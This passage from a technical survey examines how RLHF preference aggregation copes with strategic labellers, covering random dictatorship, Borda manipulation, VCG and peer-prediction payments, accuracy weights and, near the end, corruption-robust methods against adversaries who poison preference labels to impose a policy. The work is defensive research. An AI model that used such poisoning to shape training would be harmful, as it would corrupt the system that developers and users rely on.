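The first inequality holds because it drops the rewards of everyone except the person drawn, and those rewards cannot be negative. The second holds because nobody prefers $\pi^*$ to their own favourite. This guarantee matches the upper limit of $1/k$ that Kleine Buening and colleagues state for all strategyproof methods.

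The worst-case welfare loss from random dictatorship grows with the number of options. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) studies voters who choose noisily under the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to rankings. With $m$ options, the best possible welfare is at most $me^{\beta}$ times what random dictatorship achieves, where $\beta$ measures how consistently people choose. In some elections the ratio is close to $m$. A query with two responses has $m = 2$, but $m$ is much larger for an unrestricted choice among all possible texts.

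The guarantee of $1/k$ also depends on what counts as zero reward. In the two-query example, the lottery's average welfare is 1/9, which is 11 per cent of the best possible welfare of 1. This is below one third because some rewards are negative when coin tossing counts as zero. If each labeller's worst outcome counted as zero instead, the same lottery would achieve 81 per cent.

With coin tossing as the zero point, no positive guarantee is possible. Suppose that always choosing the first response to a single query gives one labeller 10 and costs nine others 1 each. This raises average welfare by 0.1. A random dictatorship chooses it only 10 per cent of the time, and its expected welfare is

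$$0.1\times0.1-0.9\times0.1=-0.08,$$

which is worse than tossing a coin. Proposition 3 of Wojtowicz and colleagues states the general result. Whatever probabilities the developers fix in advance, there are preferences for which random dictatorship achieves as small a fraction of the best welfare as one likes, or less than nothing. (The only exception is when a single person's welfare counts.)

Other strategyproof rules face the same problem on a single query, because they can use only the direction of each preference. A rule that favours the nine labellers does harm when the tenth cares a great deal, and one that favours the tenth does harm when that person cares very little.

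The loss is small when labellers want similar things. By Proposition 6, it is at most the width of the set of possible impacts times the average distance between the labellers' parameters and their mean.

### Pooled RLHF as a random labeller

Ordinary RLHF fits one parameter $\hat\theta$ to everybody's labels and has no explicit lottery. Let $\mu_z$ be the share of labels on query $z$ that favour the first response. At the maximum likelihood estimate,

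$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{training}}\left[\left(\mu_z-\sigma(\langle\hat\theta,v_z\rangle)\right)v_z\right]=0 .$$

If each query comes up as often in deployment as in training, rearranging this equation gives the impact of the deployed model:

$$\psi(\hat\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\left[(\mu_z-\tfrac12)\,v_z\right].$$

A system that answered each query by drawing a labeller at random and copying that person's choice would have exactly this impact (Proposition 4). The model therefore reproduces the choices of a random labeller, including the noise in the labels.

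When labels are noisy, a labeller can gain by choosing more consistently than they honestly would. Suppose all $k$ labellers judge every query equally often, and one of them prefers a response by $g$. Their honest labels favour it with probability $\sigma(g)$. By choosing it every time, they raise the probability that the system gives it by $(1-\sigma(g))/k$, which is worth

$$\frac1k\cdot\frac{g}{1+e^{g}}$$

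to them. Corollary 3 states that no lie is the best one, because claiming a still larger parameter always gains a little more. But the expression above never exceeds $0.28/k$, a value it reaches when $g$ is about 1.28. With 100 labellers and unlimited data, a labeller can gain at most 0.0028 per query.

As labellers become more consistent, even this gain disappears. If every labeller always chooses the response they prefer, $\mu_z$ is the share of labellers who prefer the first response, and pooled RLHF becomes a random dictatorship (Corollary 1). If labellers judge some queries more often than others, they have more influence on those queries, and the result is a more general form of voting by issues that is still strategyproof.

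Corollary 4 describes how quickly this happens. Multiply all the labellers' parameters by a precision $\eta$, and let $m_i$ be the size of labeller $i$'s weakest preference on any query before this scaling. With $\lambda_i$ for labeller $i$'s share of the labels, the distance between the impact of pooled RLHF and that of the random dictatorship is at most

$$\mathbb{E}_z\|v_z\|\;\sum_{i=1}^k \lambda_i e^{-\eta m_i}.$$

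If everyone's weakest preference is 0.5, the sum falls from 0.61 at $\eta=1$ to 0.007 at $\eta=10$. If everyone's weakest preference is 0.01, the sum is still 0.90 at $\eta=10$, so the bound guarantees little when people are nearly indifferent about even one query.

Real labels are fairly consistent but not deterministic. In a study of kidney allocation that Wojtowicz and colleagues reanalyse, 23 per cent of the comparisons repeated a question the person had already answered, and people changed their answer in 6.9 per cent of these repeats.

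### When the Borda manipulation works

This result follows from the same equation as the earlier finding that pooled RLHF ranks outputs by the Borda count, which labellers can manipulate even with deterministic labels. The two results seem to conflict because the system uses the fitted rewards differently in each case.

In the earlier example, labeller 1 ranked the outputs A, B, C, D but labelled as if the ranking were A, C, D, B. This put A ahead of B in total wins. If the system is given every pair of the four outputs equally often and chooses from each pair using the fitted probabilities, it produces each output in proportion to its wins in the labels.

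| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest labels | 7/18 | 8/18 | 2/18 | 1/18 |
| Labeller 1's lie | 7/18 | 6/18 | 3/18 | 2/18 |

The lie replaces some of B with C and D, which labeller 1 likes less, and leaves A as frequent as before. If A, B, C and D are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 to labeller 1, the lie lowers their expected reward from 2.17 to 2. If the system instead always gives the output with the highest fitted reward, the same lie replaces B with A and raises labeller 1's reward from 2 to 3.

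In RLHF, the penalty for moving away from the starting policy determines which of these cases is closer. If the starting policy gives two responses equally often and the penalty has strength $\lambda$, the trained policy chooses the first with probability

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{\hat r_1-\hat r_2}{\lambda}\right).$$

The policy reproduces the fitted probabilities only at $\lambda=1$. After the lie, the fitted rewards of A and B are 1.04 and 0.60, so the policy chooses A over B 61 per cent of the time at $\lambda=1$ and about 99 per cent of the time at $\lambda=0.1$. With a weak penalty, the policy therefore comes close to picking a single winner, and labellers regain the incentive to manipulate the Borda count.

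### Training on the queries that the system will meet

The result also fails if training and deployment use different queries. Suppose the labellers compare all six pairs, but the deployed system only chooses between A and B. It chooses A 33 per cent of the time with honest labels and 61 per cent of the time after labeller 1's lie, even though the labels are deterministic and the system answers with the fitted probabilities. The false labels on C and D no longer harm labeller 1, because the system never makes those choices. Labeller 1 could not have told this lie if the labellers had compared only A and B.

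The choice of comparison pairs also affects welfare, even if every labeller is honest. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the ratio of the best achievable welfare to the welfare an alignment method delivers, and finds that this ratio has no upper limit for RLHF if developers don't draw the pairs independently from one distribution.

Matching the queries can conflict with learning what people want. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) sampled sets of four responses from each of 21 language models. Averaged over the models, only 15 per cent of the sets contained a response that expressed traditional values, although many people in their surveys preferred such responses. Labellers who see only typical responses therefore can't reveal that preference.

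Zhang and colleagues solved this by asking one model to write four responses at once that represent diverse values, which raised the figure to 60 per cent. They used this approach to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in five countries. But a system that normally produces similar responses won't often choose between pairs like these. Developers could weight each comparison by how often the deployed system will face it, if they can predict this and the training data include every kind of pair that matters.

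### Welfare losses in four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated what random dictatorship would cost with preferences from four datasets of real choices:

- In the kidney data, people chose which of two patients should receive a transplant. The patients differed in five features, such as years on the waiting list and expected years of life gained.
- In the food data, 19 people involved with the charity 412 Food Rescue each made 45 choices about which organisation should receive a donation, based on seven features.
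- In Moral Machine, an online experiment, people decided which of two groups a vehicle should spare. The groups contained up to 20 types of character.
- From Community Alignment, they used 2,387 annotators with at least 20 choices each. A language model converted the responses into numbers, which they reduced to 15 features that people can interpret.

They fitted a Bradley-Terry parameter to each person's choices and treated the observed queries as the ones the system would receive, so the matching condition holds by construction. They then compared the uniform random dictatorship with the policy that maximises average welfare. The calculations assume that everyone answers honestly, so the losses come from the rule itself.

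| Dataset | Average majority margin | Welfare lost | Loss if all margins and strengths were equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 0.66 | 15.7% | 34% |
| Community Alignment | 0.60 | 26.0% | 40% |
| Food distribution | 0.52 | 31.0% | 48% |
| Moral Machine | 0.41 | 41.8% | 59% |

The majority margin is the gap between the shares of people who favour each response, so 0.66 corresponds to a split of 83 to 17. The last column gives a simple benchmark, which assumes that everyone cares equally about every query and that every query has the same margin $M$. The best policy would then gain $M$ for each unit of preference strength and the lottery $M^2$, so the lottery would lose a fraction $1-M$ of the best policy's gain. The measured losses are smaller, partly because real margins vary and the lottery picks the minority's response most often on evenly divided queries, where even the best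 policy has little to gain.

These losses are much smaller than the unlimited loss of Proposition 3, but still considerable. A majority vote on each query is also strategyproof and would lose nothing if everyone cared equally. Wojtowicz and colleagues do not report how it would perform with the preferences in these datasets.

Errors in the fitted parameters can make people look more divided than they are, which may explain part of the loss. The problem is probably worst for Moral Machine, where the fitted parameters predicted only 60.1 per cent of the choices that Wojtowicz and colleagues held back for testing, compared with 87.8 per cent in the kidney data. Adding squared features to the linear model improved both measures of predictive fit only in the kidney data. If that quadratic model were correct, using the linear model's decisions there would reduce welfare by about 1 per cent.

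Individual welfare also varies widely around these averages. In Community Alignment, random dictatorship, pooled RLHF and the policy with the highest average welfare would each leave some annotators worse off than coin tossing would. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that developers can maximise average welfare subject to a minimum for each person by solving a linear optimisation problem in impact space.

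However, such minimums depend on how strongly people claim to care, so labellers can exploit them. Suppose there is only one query, and always choosing the first response gives labeller 1 a welfare of 3 and the other two labellers −1 each. The average is positive, but nobody's welfare may fall below −0.5, so the system chooses the first response 75 per cent of the time, which leaves labellers 2 and 3 at −0.5. If labeller 2 claims that always choosing it would give them −1.25 instead of −1, the system chooses it only 70 per cent of the time, and labeller 2's true welfare rises to −0.4.

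## Paying labellers or weighting them by accuracy

The voting rules mostly ignore how strongly labellers care, because labellers can exaggerate without penalty. Payments make exaggeration expensive. Another approach gives more influence to labellers whose earlier answers proved right, so a false answer reduces their influence later.

### Charging people for their influence

Suppose a system must always give one of two responses, A or B. Labeller 1 would pay 3 dollars to have A instead of B, and labellers 2 and 3 would each pay 1 dollar to have B instead of A. A majority vote selects B, although A is worth more in total.

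Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) rule, everybody reports these values, the response with the highest total wins, and each person pays for the loss they cause the others. Here A wins by 3 to 2. Without labeller 1, B would have won, which is worth 2 dollars in total to the other two, so labeller 1 pays 2 dollars and still gains 1 dollar. Labellers 2 and 3 did not change the result, so they pay nothing.

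Labeller 2 could make B win by claiming a value of 3 dollars. Labeller 1 would then lose 3 dollars and labeller 3 would gain 1, so labeller 2 would owe 2 dollars for a response worth only 1 dollar more to them.

To see why honesty is always best, write $v_i(x)$ for person $i$'s true value for outcome $x$ and $\hat v_j$ for the values that the others report. If the rule picks $x$, person $i$'s value minus the charge is

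$$\Big[v_i(x)+\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(x)\Big]-\max_y\sum_{j\neq i}\hat v_j(y).$$

Person $i$ cannot affect the last term. The rule picks the outcome with the highest total reported value, so if person $i$ is honest, it maximises the expression in brackets. This argument works for any set of outcomes, so the features need not vary independently, as they must for the median algorithm.

VCG does not prevent collusion. If labellers 2 and 3 each claim to value B at 4 dollars, B wins 8 to 3. Neither of them pays anything, because B would still have won 4 to 3 with only one of them.

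### Payments for a shared model

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply this idea to groups that share one fine-tuned model, such as hospitals in the same city. Each group reports a reward model and its number of members, $w_i$. The provider then trains the policy to maximise

$$\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{E}\left[r_i(y)\right]-D(\pi,\pi_{\text{start}}),$$

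where $D$ is a penalty for moving away from the starting policy.

Without payments, a group can almost always gain by lying. Sun and colleagues' Theorem 4.2 covers groups that prefer some outputs to others but get a positive reward even from their least favourite. Such a group can gain by understating that lowest reward, whatever the other groups report, as long as the trained policy gives every output some probability. Theorem 4.3 gives a condition under which groups can also gain when their lowest reward is zero, and they argue that this condition usually holds.

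For example, take two groups with one member each and a starting policy that gives outputs $a$ and $b$ equally often. The penalty is the usual KL divergence with a strength of 1. Group 1's reward is 1 from $a$ and 0.5 from $b$, and group 2's is 0 from $a$ and 1 from $b$.

| | Group 1 is honest | Group 1 reports 1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of $a$ | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Group 1's true expected reward | 0.69 | 0.75 |
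| Group 1's payment | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Reward minus payment | 0.66 | 0.63 |

Group 1 pays the difference between two policies' scores, where a policy's score is group 2's reward minus the penalty. The first policy is the best one for group 2 alone, which scores 0.62. The second is the policy that results from the reports, which scores 0.59 if the reports are honest and 0.50 with the lie. Group 1 therefore pays 0.03 after honest reports and 0.12 after the lie.

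Proposition 4.4 states that each group then does best by reporting both its reward model and its size honestly, whatever the others report. No payment is negative, and no honest group pays more than the model is worth to it. For common penalties such as KL divergence, the payments are also nearly unique, since any others that guarantee honesty can differ only by an amount that does not depend on the group's own report. Developers could therefore pay labellers a fixed wage and deduct the charges from it.

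Sun and colleagues tested the rule with 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models. In one test, one group wanted harmless answers and the other wanted funny ones. Groups that exaggerated their size or their preferences got a model they liked better, but the payments made honesty the best choice in every case. In a simulation with five groups and ten outputs, a group reported a reward 0.1 too low for its least favourite output and 0.1 too high for its favourite. This raised the group's true reward by 0.018 on average, but after the payment it was 0.006 worse off.

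### Noisy rewards and the price of a unit

The provider may have only an imperfect version of each group's reward model. If the error is at most $\varepsilon$ for every output, the gain from lying is at most $2w_i\varepsilon$ (Theorem 4.12).

The same argument applies to rewards estimated from comparisons. In the linear model of Kleine Buening and colleagues, a labeller's data determine the value of every policy to within $f\kappa_i$, where $f$ is the radius of the confidence set and $\kappa_i$ is the uniform coverage coefficient. With VCG payments, that labeller could therefore gain at most $2f\kappa_i$ by lying. This bound, like the one for the median algorithm, halves when the number of comparisons quadruples. But it holds without the hyperrectangle assumption, and the policy can be chosen to maximise average reward instead of following the median.

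However, the payments require rewards in units of money, and how consistently a labeller chooses an output does not show how much they would pay for it. Suppose the values in the three-person example were rewards estimated from comparisons, and the developers charged 1 dollar per unit. If a unit were worth 5 dollars to labeller 2, they would pay 2 dollars and gain 5 by claiming a value of 3. Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that rewards are in money and on a common scale, for example one on which everybody's favourite output is worth 1.

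Even if developers knew what each person would pay, a rule that maximises total value in money would give rich people more influence, because they can usually pay more for the same improvement.

### Payments for opinions

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lets labellers report probabilities instead of choosing one response. In one example, a labeller gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, while everybody else gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The aggregation rule takes the lowest probability for each answer, 0.2 and 0.4, and rescales these to 1/3 and 2/3. The first labeller can change the result to exactly 0.6 and 0.4, their own probabilities, by reporting 13/15 and 2/15 instead.

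Park and colleagues assume that each labeller wants the combined opinion to be close to their own. Their rule picks the opinion with the smallest total distance to all the reports, and each labeller pays for the extra distance they impose on the others. The printed formula for this charge uses the labeller's own report where it should use the others', apparently by mistake. According to Theorem 5.1, honest reporting is each labeller's best strategy under this rule, and the rule maximises welfare. By Theorem 5.2, many common ways of pooling probabilities, including the geometric mean, minimise a distance of this kind, so payments can make honesty the best strategy for them too.

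This guarantee assumes that labellers judge the distance between the combined opinion and their own by the formula the developers chose. A labeller who judges it differently may still gain by lying. As with strategyproof regression, a combined opinion closer to a labeller's own does not necessarily produce a policy they prefer.

Park and colleagues suggest that a government could collect the charges as taxes, or a company could deduct them from labellers' pay. Their experiments concern reward models for text summaries and do not test the payments.

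### When training misses the best policy

The VCG argument assumes that the developers find the policy with the highest total value, which is rarely possible with a language model. In the three-person example, suppose training starts from B and switches to A only if A leads by at least 2 dollars. With honest reports, A leads by 1 dollar, so the system stays with B. If labeller 1 claims 4 dollars instead of 3, the system switches to A. Labeller 1 then pays 2 dollars for something worth 3 to them, so they gain 1 dollar by lying.

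Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, avoid this problem by narrowing the choice. Their mechanism, MOSAIC, lets advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's reply. A language model first writes $M$ candidate replies. The mechanism then draws one of them, with the probability of reply $y_j$ proportional to

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j)}{\pi_{\text{gen}}(y_j)}\,\exp\Big(\frac1\tau\sum_i r_i(y_j)\Big).$$

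Here $\pi_{\text{gen}}$ is the model that generated the candidates, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model that would serve the user best, and $\tau$ controls how closely the result follows $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. As $M$ grows, these probabilities approach those of an ideally fine-tuned model.

Theorem 5.1 of Soumalias and colleagues states that suitable payments make honesty best for any set of candidates, even a poor one. With those payments, advertiser $i$'s expected reward minus the payment is

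$$\tau\log\sum_j \pi_{-i}(y_j)\,e^{r_i(y_j)/\tau},$$

where $\pi_{-i}$ gives the probabilities the candidates would have without advertiser $i$. For the two outputs in the table above, this formula gives group 1 the same 0.66 as the rule of Sun and colleagues.

In 1,250 test runs with two advertisers each, 20 candidate replies were almost enough to match the ideal model, provided that the model writing them had descriptions of the advertisers. The process used about as much computing power as five ordinary queries. Soumalias and colleagues also point out that an advertiser who stays out of the auction may still be harmed by the reply, unlike someone who stays out of an auction for a painting. Labellers who refuse to take part may also be harmed, since they may still have to live with the trained system.

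MOSAIC scores candidates afresh for every query, so it needs each participant's reward function when the system is in use. Developers who want to train one model in advance can use the rule of Sun and colleagues, but computing its payments for $n$ groups takes $n$ extra training runs, each leaving out one group. Sun and colleagues suggest shortening these runs, which preserves the incentive to be honest but can make some payments negative. Reusing intermediate versions of the model from the main run requires almost no extra computation, but honesty is then no longer guaranteed to be a group's best strategy.

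### Paying for careful labels

A mechanism can also pay labellers for good work, but good work is hard to recognise when nobody knows the right answer. Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser introduced in 2005, scores each person's answer by how well it predicts somebody else's.

Suppose labellers who prefer response A think another labeller has a 90 per cent chance of choosing A, while those who prefer B put the chance at 60 per cent. Paying labellers a dollar whenever they agree would encourage those who prefer B to choose A, because they too think the other labeller is more likely to choose A. Peer prediction instead treats a label of A as a forecast of 0.9 that the other labeller will choose A, and a label of B as a forecast of 0.6. It pays 1 dollar minus the squared difference between the forecast and the other labeller's choice, counting A as 1 and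 B as 0.

| | Expected pay for labelling A | Expected pay for labelling B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller prefers A | $0.91 | $0.82 |
| Labeller prefers B | $0.67 | $0.76 |

Both kinds of labeller earn 9 cents more per comparison by being honest. But the developers have to know the figures of 0.9 and 0.6, and honesty is best only if the other labellers are honest too. If everybody always chose A without reading the responses, they would each earn 99 cents.

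Such payments don't remove a labeller's stake in the model's behaviour. Suppose a labeller would value the effect of lying on 1,000 comparisons at 200 dollars, or 20 cents per label. If lying costs them 9 cents per label, they still gain by it. Developers could triple the payments to raise that cost to 27 cents, but they would have to pay everyone more and would need to know how large a stake a labeller might have. If the learning rule limited the gain from lying, the payments would need to outweigh only the gain that remained.

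Other payment schemes address only carelessness. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models annotators who save effort by choosing at random on some pairs. The company checks $n$ labels, for example by asking the same question twice, and pays according to the results. It earns less than it could if it observed quality directly. The shortfall is of order $1/n$ if pay rises in proportion to measured quality, and of order $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ if there is a single bonus for passing a threshold. Checking 400 labels instead of 100 would cut the shortfall to a quarter with the first contract and to slightly less than half with the second.

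Companies can also mix in golden questions, which have a known answer. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025), 90 people each judged nine pairs of responses, two of which were golden questions. Only participants who answered both correctly earned a bonus, worth half their base pay. The golden questions were pairs on which a reward model was more than 99.99 per cent certain. A strategic labeller has no reason to lie about such obvious cases, so they can answer them truthfully, collect the bonus and still lie about contested ones.

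Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, look for careless labels among ordinary chatbot users, whom a company can neither pay nor test in this way. They show users responses from a stronger and a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model 70 per cent of the time and one user does so 60 per cent of the time, that user's estimated attentiveness is one half. The company then discards the labels of inattentive users. Someone who always picks the response with their preferred political slant might choose the two models equally often, and the filter would remove their labels. But it would also remove those of a sincere user whose tastes were unrelated to the models' strength.

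### Giving accurate labellers more weight

When the right answer does become known, developers can reward accurate labellers with influence instead of money. Hao and Duan proposed such a mechanism in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) and extended it in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026). It runs for $T$ rounds. In round $t$, each of $N$ labellers reports, for each of $m$ prompts, the probability that the first response is right. The platform fine-tunes the model using a weighted average of the reports. It later learns the correct answers and updates the labellers' weights.

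All weights start at 1. If labeller $i$ reported $\hat p_{ij}$ for prompt $j$ and the correct answer was $p_j$, which is 1 or 0, the new weight is

$$w_i^{t+1}=w_i^t\left(1-\alpha\,\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m(\hat p_{ij}-p_j)^2\right).$$

The step size $\alpha$ determines how quickly inaccurate labellers lose weight. To see why honesty is best, suppose a labeller believes that the first response is right with probability $q$ but reports $x$. The expected squared error is

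$$q(1-x)^2+(1-q)x^2=(x-q)^2+q(1-q),$$

which is smallest at $x=q$. For a labeller with a belief of 0.6, the expected error is 0.24 if they are honest and 0.40 if they claim to be certain.

Small changes to the formula can destroy this property. In Hao and Duan's example, the weight is 1 for an error of at most 0.2, 0.5 for a larger error of at most 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The labeller with a belief of 0.6 then expects a weight of 0.3 from reporting honestly and 0.6 from reporting 0.8 or more. Hedge, a standard method that multiplies the weight by $e^{-\eta\times\text{error}}$, also rewards exaggeration. With $\eta=1$, a single prompt and one round of reports, a labeller with a belief of 0.8 does best by reporting about 0.9.

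### Regret

Hao and Duan measure performance by regret, which is the platform's total squared error minus that of the labeller who turns out to have been most accurate. With $\alpha=\tfrac23\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$, the regret is at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

This grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round approaches zero.

The median does not have this property. Suppose that one of three labellers always gives the right answer a probability of 1, and the other two always report 0.5. The median is 0.5, so the platform's squared error is 0.25 in every round, while the best labeller's is 0. After 1,000 rounds the median's regret is 250, compared with at most about 70 for the accuracy weights. After 4,000 rounds it is 1,000, compared with at most about 141. The simple average's regret also grows in proportion to $T$.

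Hao and Duan's 2024 and 2026 papers differ on whether the median is truthful, but they can both be right because they assume different motives for labellers. In 2024, Hao and Duan argued that labellers would all report the same number, because each wants the platform to select their report. In 2026, they cite the classical result that the median is strategyproof for people who want the outcome to be close to their own view.

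In simulations by Hao and Duan with five labellers, 20 prompts per round and 500 rounds, the most accurate labeller ended up with more than 90 per cent of the total weight. A variant that consults only one labeller per round gave the best labeller nearly 80 per cent after 2,500 rounds. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to judge whether radio channels were in use. Each of the 20 rounds used 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test examples. Their mechanism corrected more of the original model's mistakes than the median, Hedge or the other methods tested. However, the reports in this test came from radio receivers, so it is weak evidence of how people would respond to the incentives.

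Learning can also be slow. With five labellers and 500 rounds, $\alpha$ is about 0.05. Suppose a new labeller starts with a tenth of an established labeller's weight, but the new labeller's average squared error is lower by 0.2. By Hao and Duan's formula, the newcomer may need about 215 rounds to catch up, which is about four years at one round per week.

### Questions that have no answer to check

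The mechanism depends on answers that the platform can verify. In the 2026 version, for example, sensors in a road confirm after a delay whether it was congested. If the platform records the wrong answer with probability $\epsilon$, a labeller's best report differs from their true belief by at most $\epsilon$, and the average regret rises by at most $2\epsilon$.

But many RLHF labels record which response somebody likes better, and no sensor can measure that. In the 2024 version, the platform treats its customers' experience as the correct answer, so labellers do best by predicting what customers will prefer. Suppose 70 per cent of customers prefer short answers, and a labeller who personally prefers long ones gives the short answer a probability of 0.1. Their expected squared error is 0.57, compared with 0.21 for a second labeller who reports 0.7. With $\alpha=0.05$ and one prompt per round,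 the second labeller can expect about six times as much weight after 100 rounds. The mechanism therefore rewards labellers for reporting what customers want, which may be useful to a company, but labellers with unusual tastes lose influence if they report them. The experiments in the 2024 paper used summaries of Reddit posts, with random numbers in place of both the labellers' preferences and the correct answers.

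Hao and Duan also assume that labellers want weight for its own sake, or for payments that depend on it. In their proof, a labeller tries to maximise the sum of their weights over all rounds, regardless of what the model learns. A labeller who cares about what the model learns would want weight in order to influence it. In the last round, such a labeller loses nothing by lying. If they hold 90 per cent of the total weight, reporting 1 instead of their true belief of 0.6 raises the weighted average by 0.36.

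Even in earlier rounds, lying reduces a labeller's weight only slightly. With $\alpha=0.05$, reporting 1 instead of 0.6 on every prompt reduces it by about 0.8 per cent, and lying about only one prompt in 20 reduces it by about 0.04 per cent. A labeller with a strong interest in a few questions can therefore build up influence by answering the rest honestly, then lie about those few.

### Costs, information and motives

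Payments and accuracy weights avoid some of the losses of the payment-free offline rules, but they require information that the other rules do without.

| Approach | Main cost | What the developers need | What labellers are assumed to want |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCG payments | Charges, and an extra training run for each participant | Rewards in units of money, and a way to find the best policy | A better policy, minus the charge |
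| Peer prediction | A payment for each scored label | How each label should change the forecast of another person's label | Higher pay |
| Accuracy weights | Many rounds of labelling | Correct answers, at least after a delay | Weight in future rounds |
| Median of weights | Lost welfare when strong minorities oppose weak majorities | A separate estimate for each labeller, and features that policies can vary independently | A better policy |
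| Random dictatorship | 16 to 42 per cent of welfare in the four datasets of Wojtowicz and colleagues | Each labeller's preferred policy | A better policy |

Accuracy weights in their usual form don't work in the offline setting, because all the labels arrive before any weight can change. Developers could still score labellers on a set of checkable questions and use the scores to weight their other labels. For a medical chatbot, this makes sense when the other labels also concern facts, such as the correct dose of a drug. It makes less sense for deciding how blunt the chatbot should be about a poor prognosis, because knowing the right dose doesn't give someone more right than anyone else to decide that. A labeller with an agenda could also study for the checkable questions to gain more influence over the others.

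## Methods that treat false labels as corruption

The rules described so far all depend on assumptions about what labellers want. Methods for learning from corrupted feedback do not need those assumptions. They limit the harm that false labels can do to the trained policy, whatever the reason the labels are false.

Kleine Buening and colleagues contrast this adversarial view with their own strategic one. The adversary may be a saboteur or, as in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025), someone who wants to impose a particular policy. A method for adversaries has to withstand the most harmful false labels possible, but it can rely on there being few of them. Strategyproof methods have to work even if many people would lie, and can rely instead on people following their own interests.

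### The contamination model

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can inspect all $N$ honest comparisons and then change up to $\varepsilon N$ of them arbitrarily, by flipping labels, altering the features of the compared outputs, or both. Here $\varepsilon$ is a share of the data, whereas earlier it was a gain from lying.

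*SquareχPO* (2025) borrows a milder model from classical statistics, in which each label has a fixed probability of coming from a bad distribution. Nobody chooses which labels are false, and this can make a large difference. In the earlier dataset, 99 per cent of the pairs test detail and 1 per cent test caution. An attacker who may change 1 per cent of the labels can falsify every label on caution, whereas random corruption at the same rate would affect only about 1 per cent of them.

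$\varepsilon$ is the share of labels that are false, not the share of labellers who lie. It is 5 per cent if one of 20 labellers always lies, or if all 20 lie about one comparison in 20.

Mandal and colleagues also assume that all honest labels come from a single reward function, so their method treats a sincere minority's labels as corruption whose influence should be removed.

### Trimming implausible labels

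Mandal and colleagues first estimate the rewards in a way that resists false labels, then build a confidence set around the estimate, and finally choose a policy pessimistically. For the first step they use a trimmed likelihood:

$$\hat\theta=\arg\max_\theta\;\max_{|S|=(1-\varepsilon)N}\;\sum_{j\in S}\log P_\theta(o^j).$$

The algorithm first filters out unusual feature vectors, because an attacker may have altered the outputs as well as the labels. It then fits a parameter, drops the share $\varepsilon$ of labels that are least probable under that parameter, fits again, and repeats until the fit stops improving.

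Consider 100 comparisons of the same kind, in which A is truly better than B by 1, and let the algorithm drop 10 labels.

| | A wins | B wins | Ordinary estimate | Trimmed estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest labels | 73 | 27 | 0.99 | 1.46 |
| 10 labels flipped towards B | 63 | 37 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| 10 labels flipped towards A | 83 | 17 | 1.59 | 2.47 |

Trimming helps when the false labels contradict the majority but does harm when they agree with it, because the algorithm then drops honest labels for B and keeps the false ones for A. An exaggerating labeller produces false labels that agree with the majority. Trimming also distorts honest data, since it treats ordinary randomness as corruption. All these errors shrink as $\varepsilon$ decreases. If the attacker can flip only one label and the algorithm drops only one, the trimmed estimate is at most about 1.09.

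The loss of welfare that Mandal and colleagues can guarantee depends on coverage. If the pairs test every direction in feature space, the bound is proportional to $\varepsilon\, e^{\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}}$, which is slightly worse than $\varepsilon$. If the pairs cover only what a good policy would produce, the bound is of order $\varepsilon^{1/4}$. A further condition on that policy's average features improves this to $\sqrt\varepsilon$. Without their other factors, the three expressions have these values:

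| False share | Every direction covered | Good policy covered, with the further condition | Good policy covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 5% | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

More comparisons do not reduce these figures, because the attacker's share grows with the dataset.

The other factors in these bounds can be large. With ten features and a single step, the middle bound contains $d^{3/2}\sqrt\varepsilon$, which is about 3.2 when 1 per cent of the data are false. This is already the highest reward the model allows. The first bound also requires the coverage constant to be at least $5\varepsilon$. When feature vectors have length at most 1, that constant cannot exceed $4/d$, so the theorem applies only if the false share is at most $0.8/d$, which is 8 per cent for ten features and 0.02 per cent for 4,096. Mandal and colleagues report preliminary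 simulations in a grid world but no tests on language models.

### An error term for every label

Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep all the labels but give each one its own error term $\delta_i$. If $\Delta_i$ is the reward of the chosen output minus that of the rejected one, the method minimises

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\sigma(\Delta_i+\delta_i)+\lambda\sum_{i=1}^n|\delta_i| .$$

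The penalty keeps most error terms at zero. A label that strongly contradicts the fitted rewards gets a positive $\delta_i$, which explains part of the contradiction without changing the rewards.

Under the ordinary logistic loss, a label pulls on the estimated difference with a force of up to 1. With the penalty set to $\lambda=c/n$, the error term caps this force at $c$, much as minimising absolute error caps the pull of a report in regression. With $c=0.5$ and the honest labels above, the 27 labels for B pull with a total force of 13.5. The 73 labels for A balance this force at an estimated difference of 1.48, so this method also overstates a preference when honest labels are noisy.

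Theorem 4.4 of Bukharin and colleagues bounds the squared error in the rewards by a constant times

$$\frac{4s}{n}+\frac{C_0\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|}{n},$$

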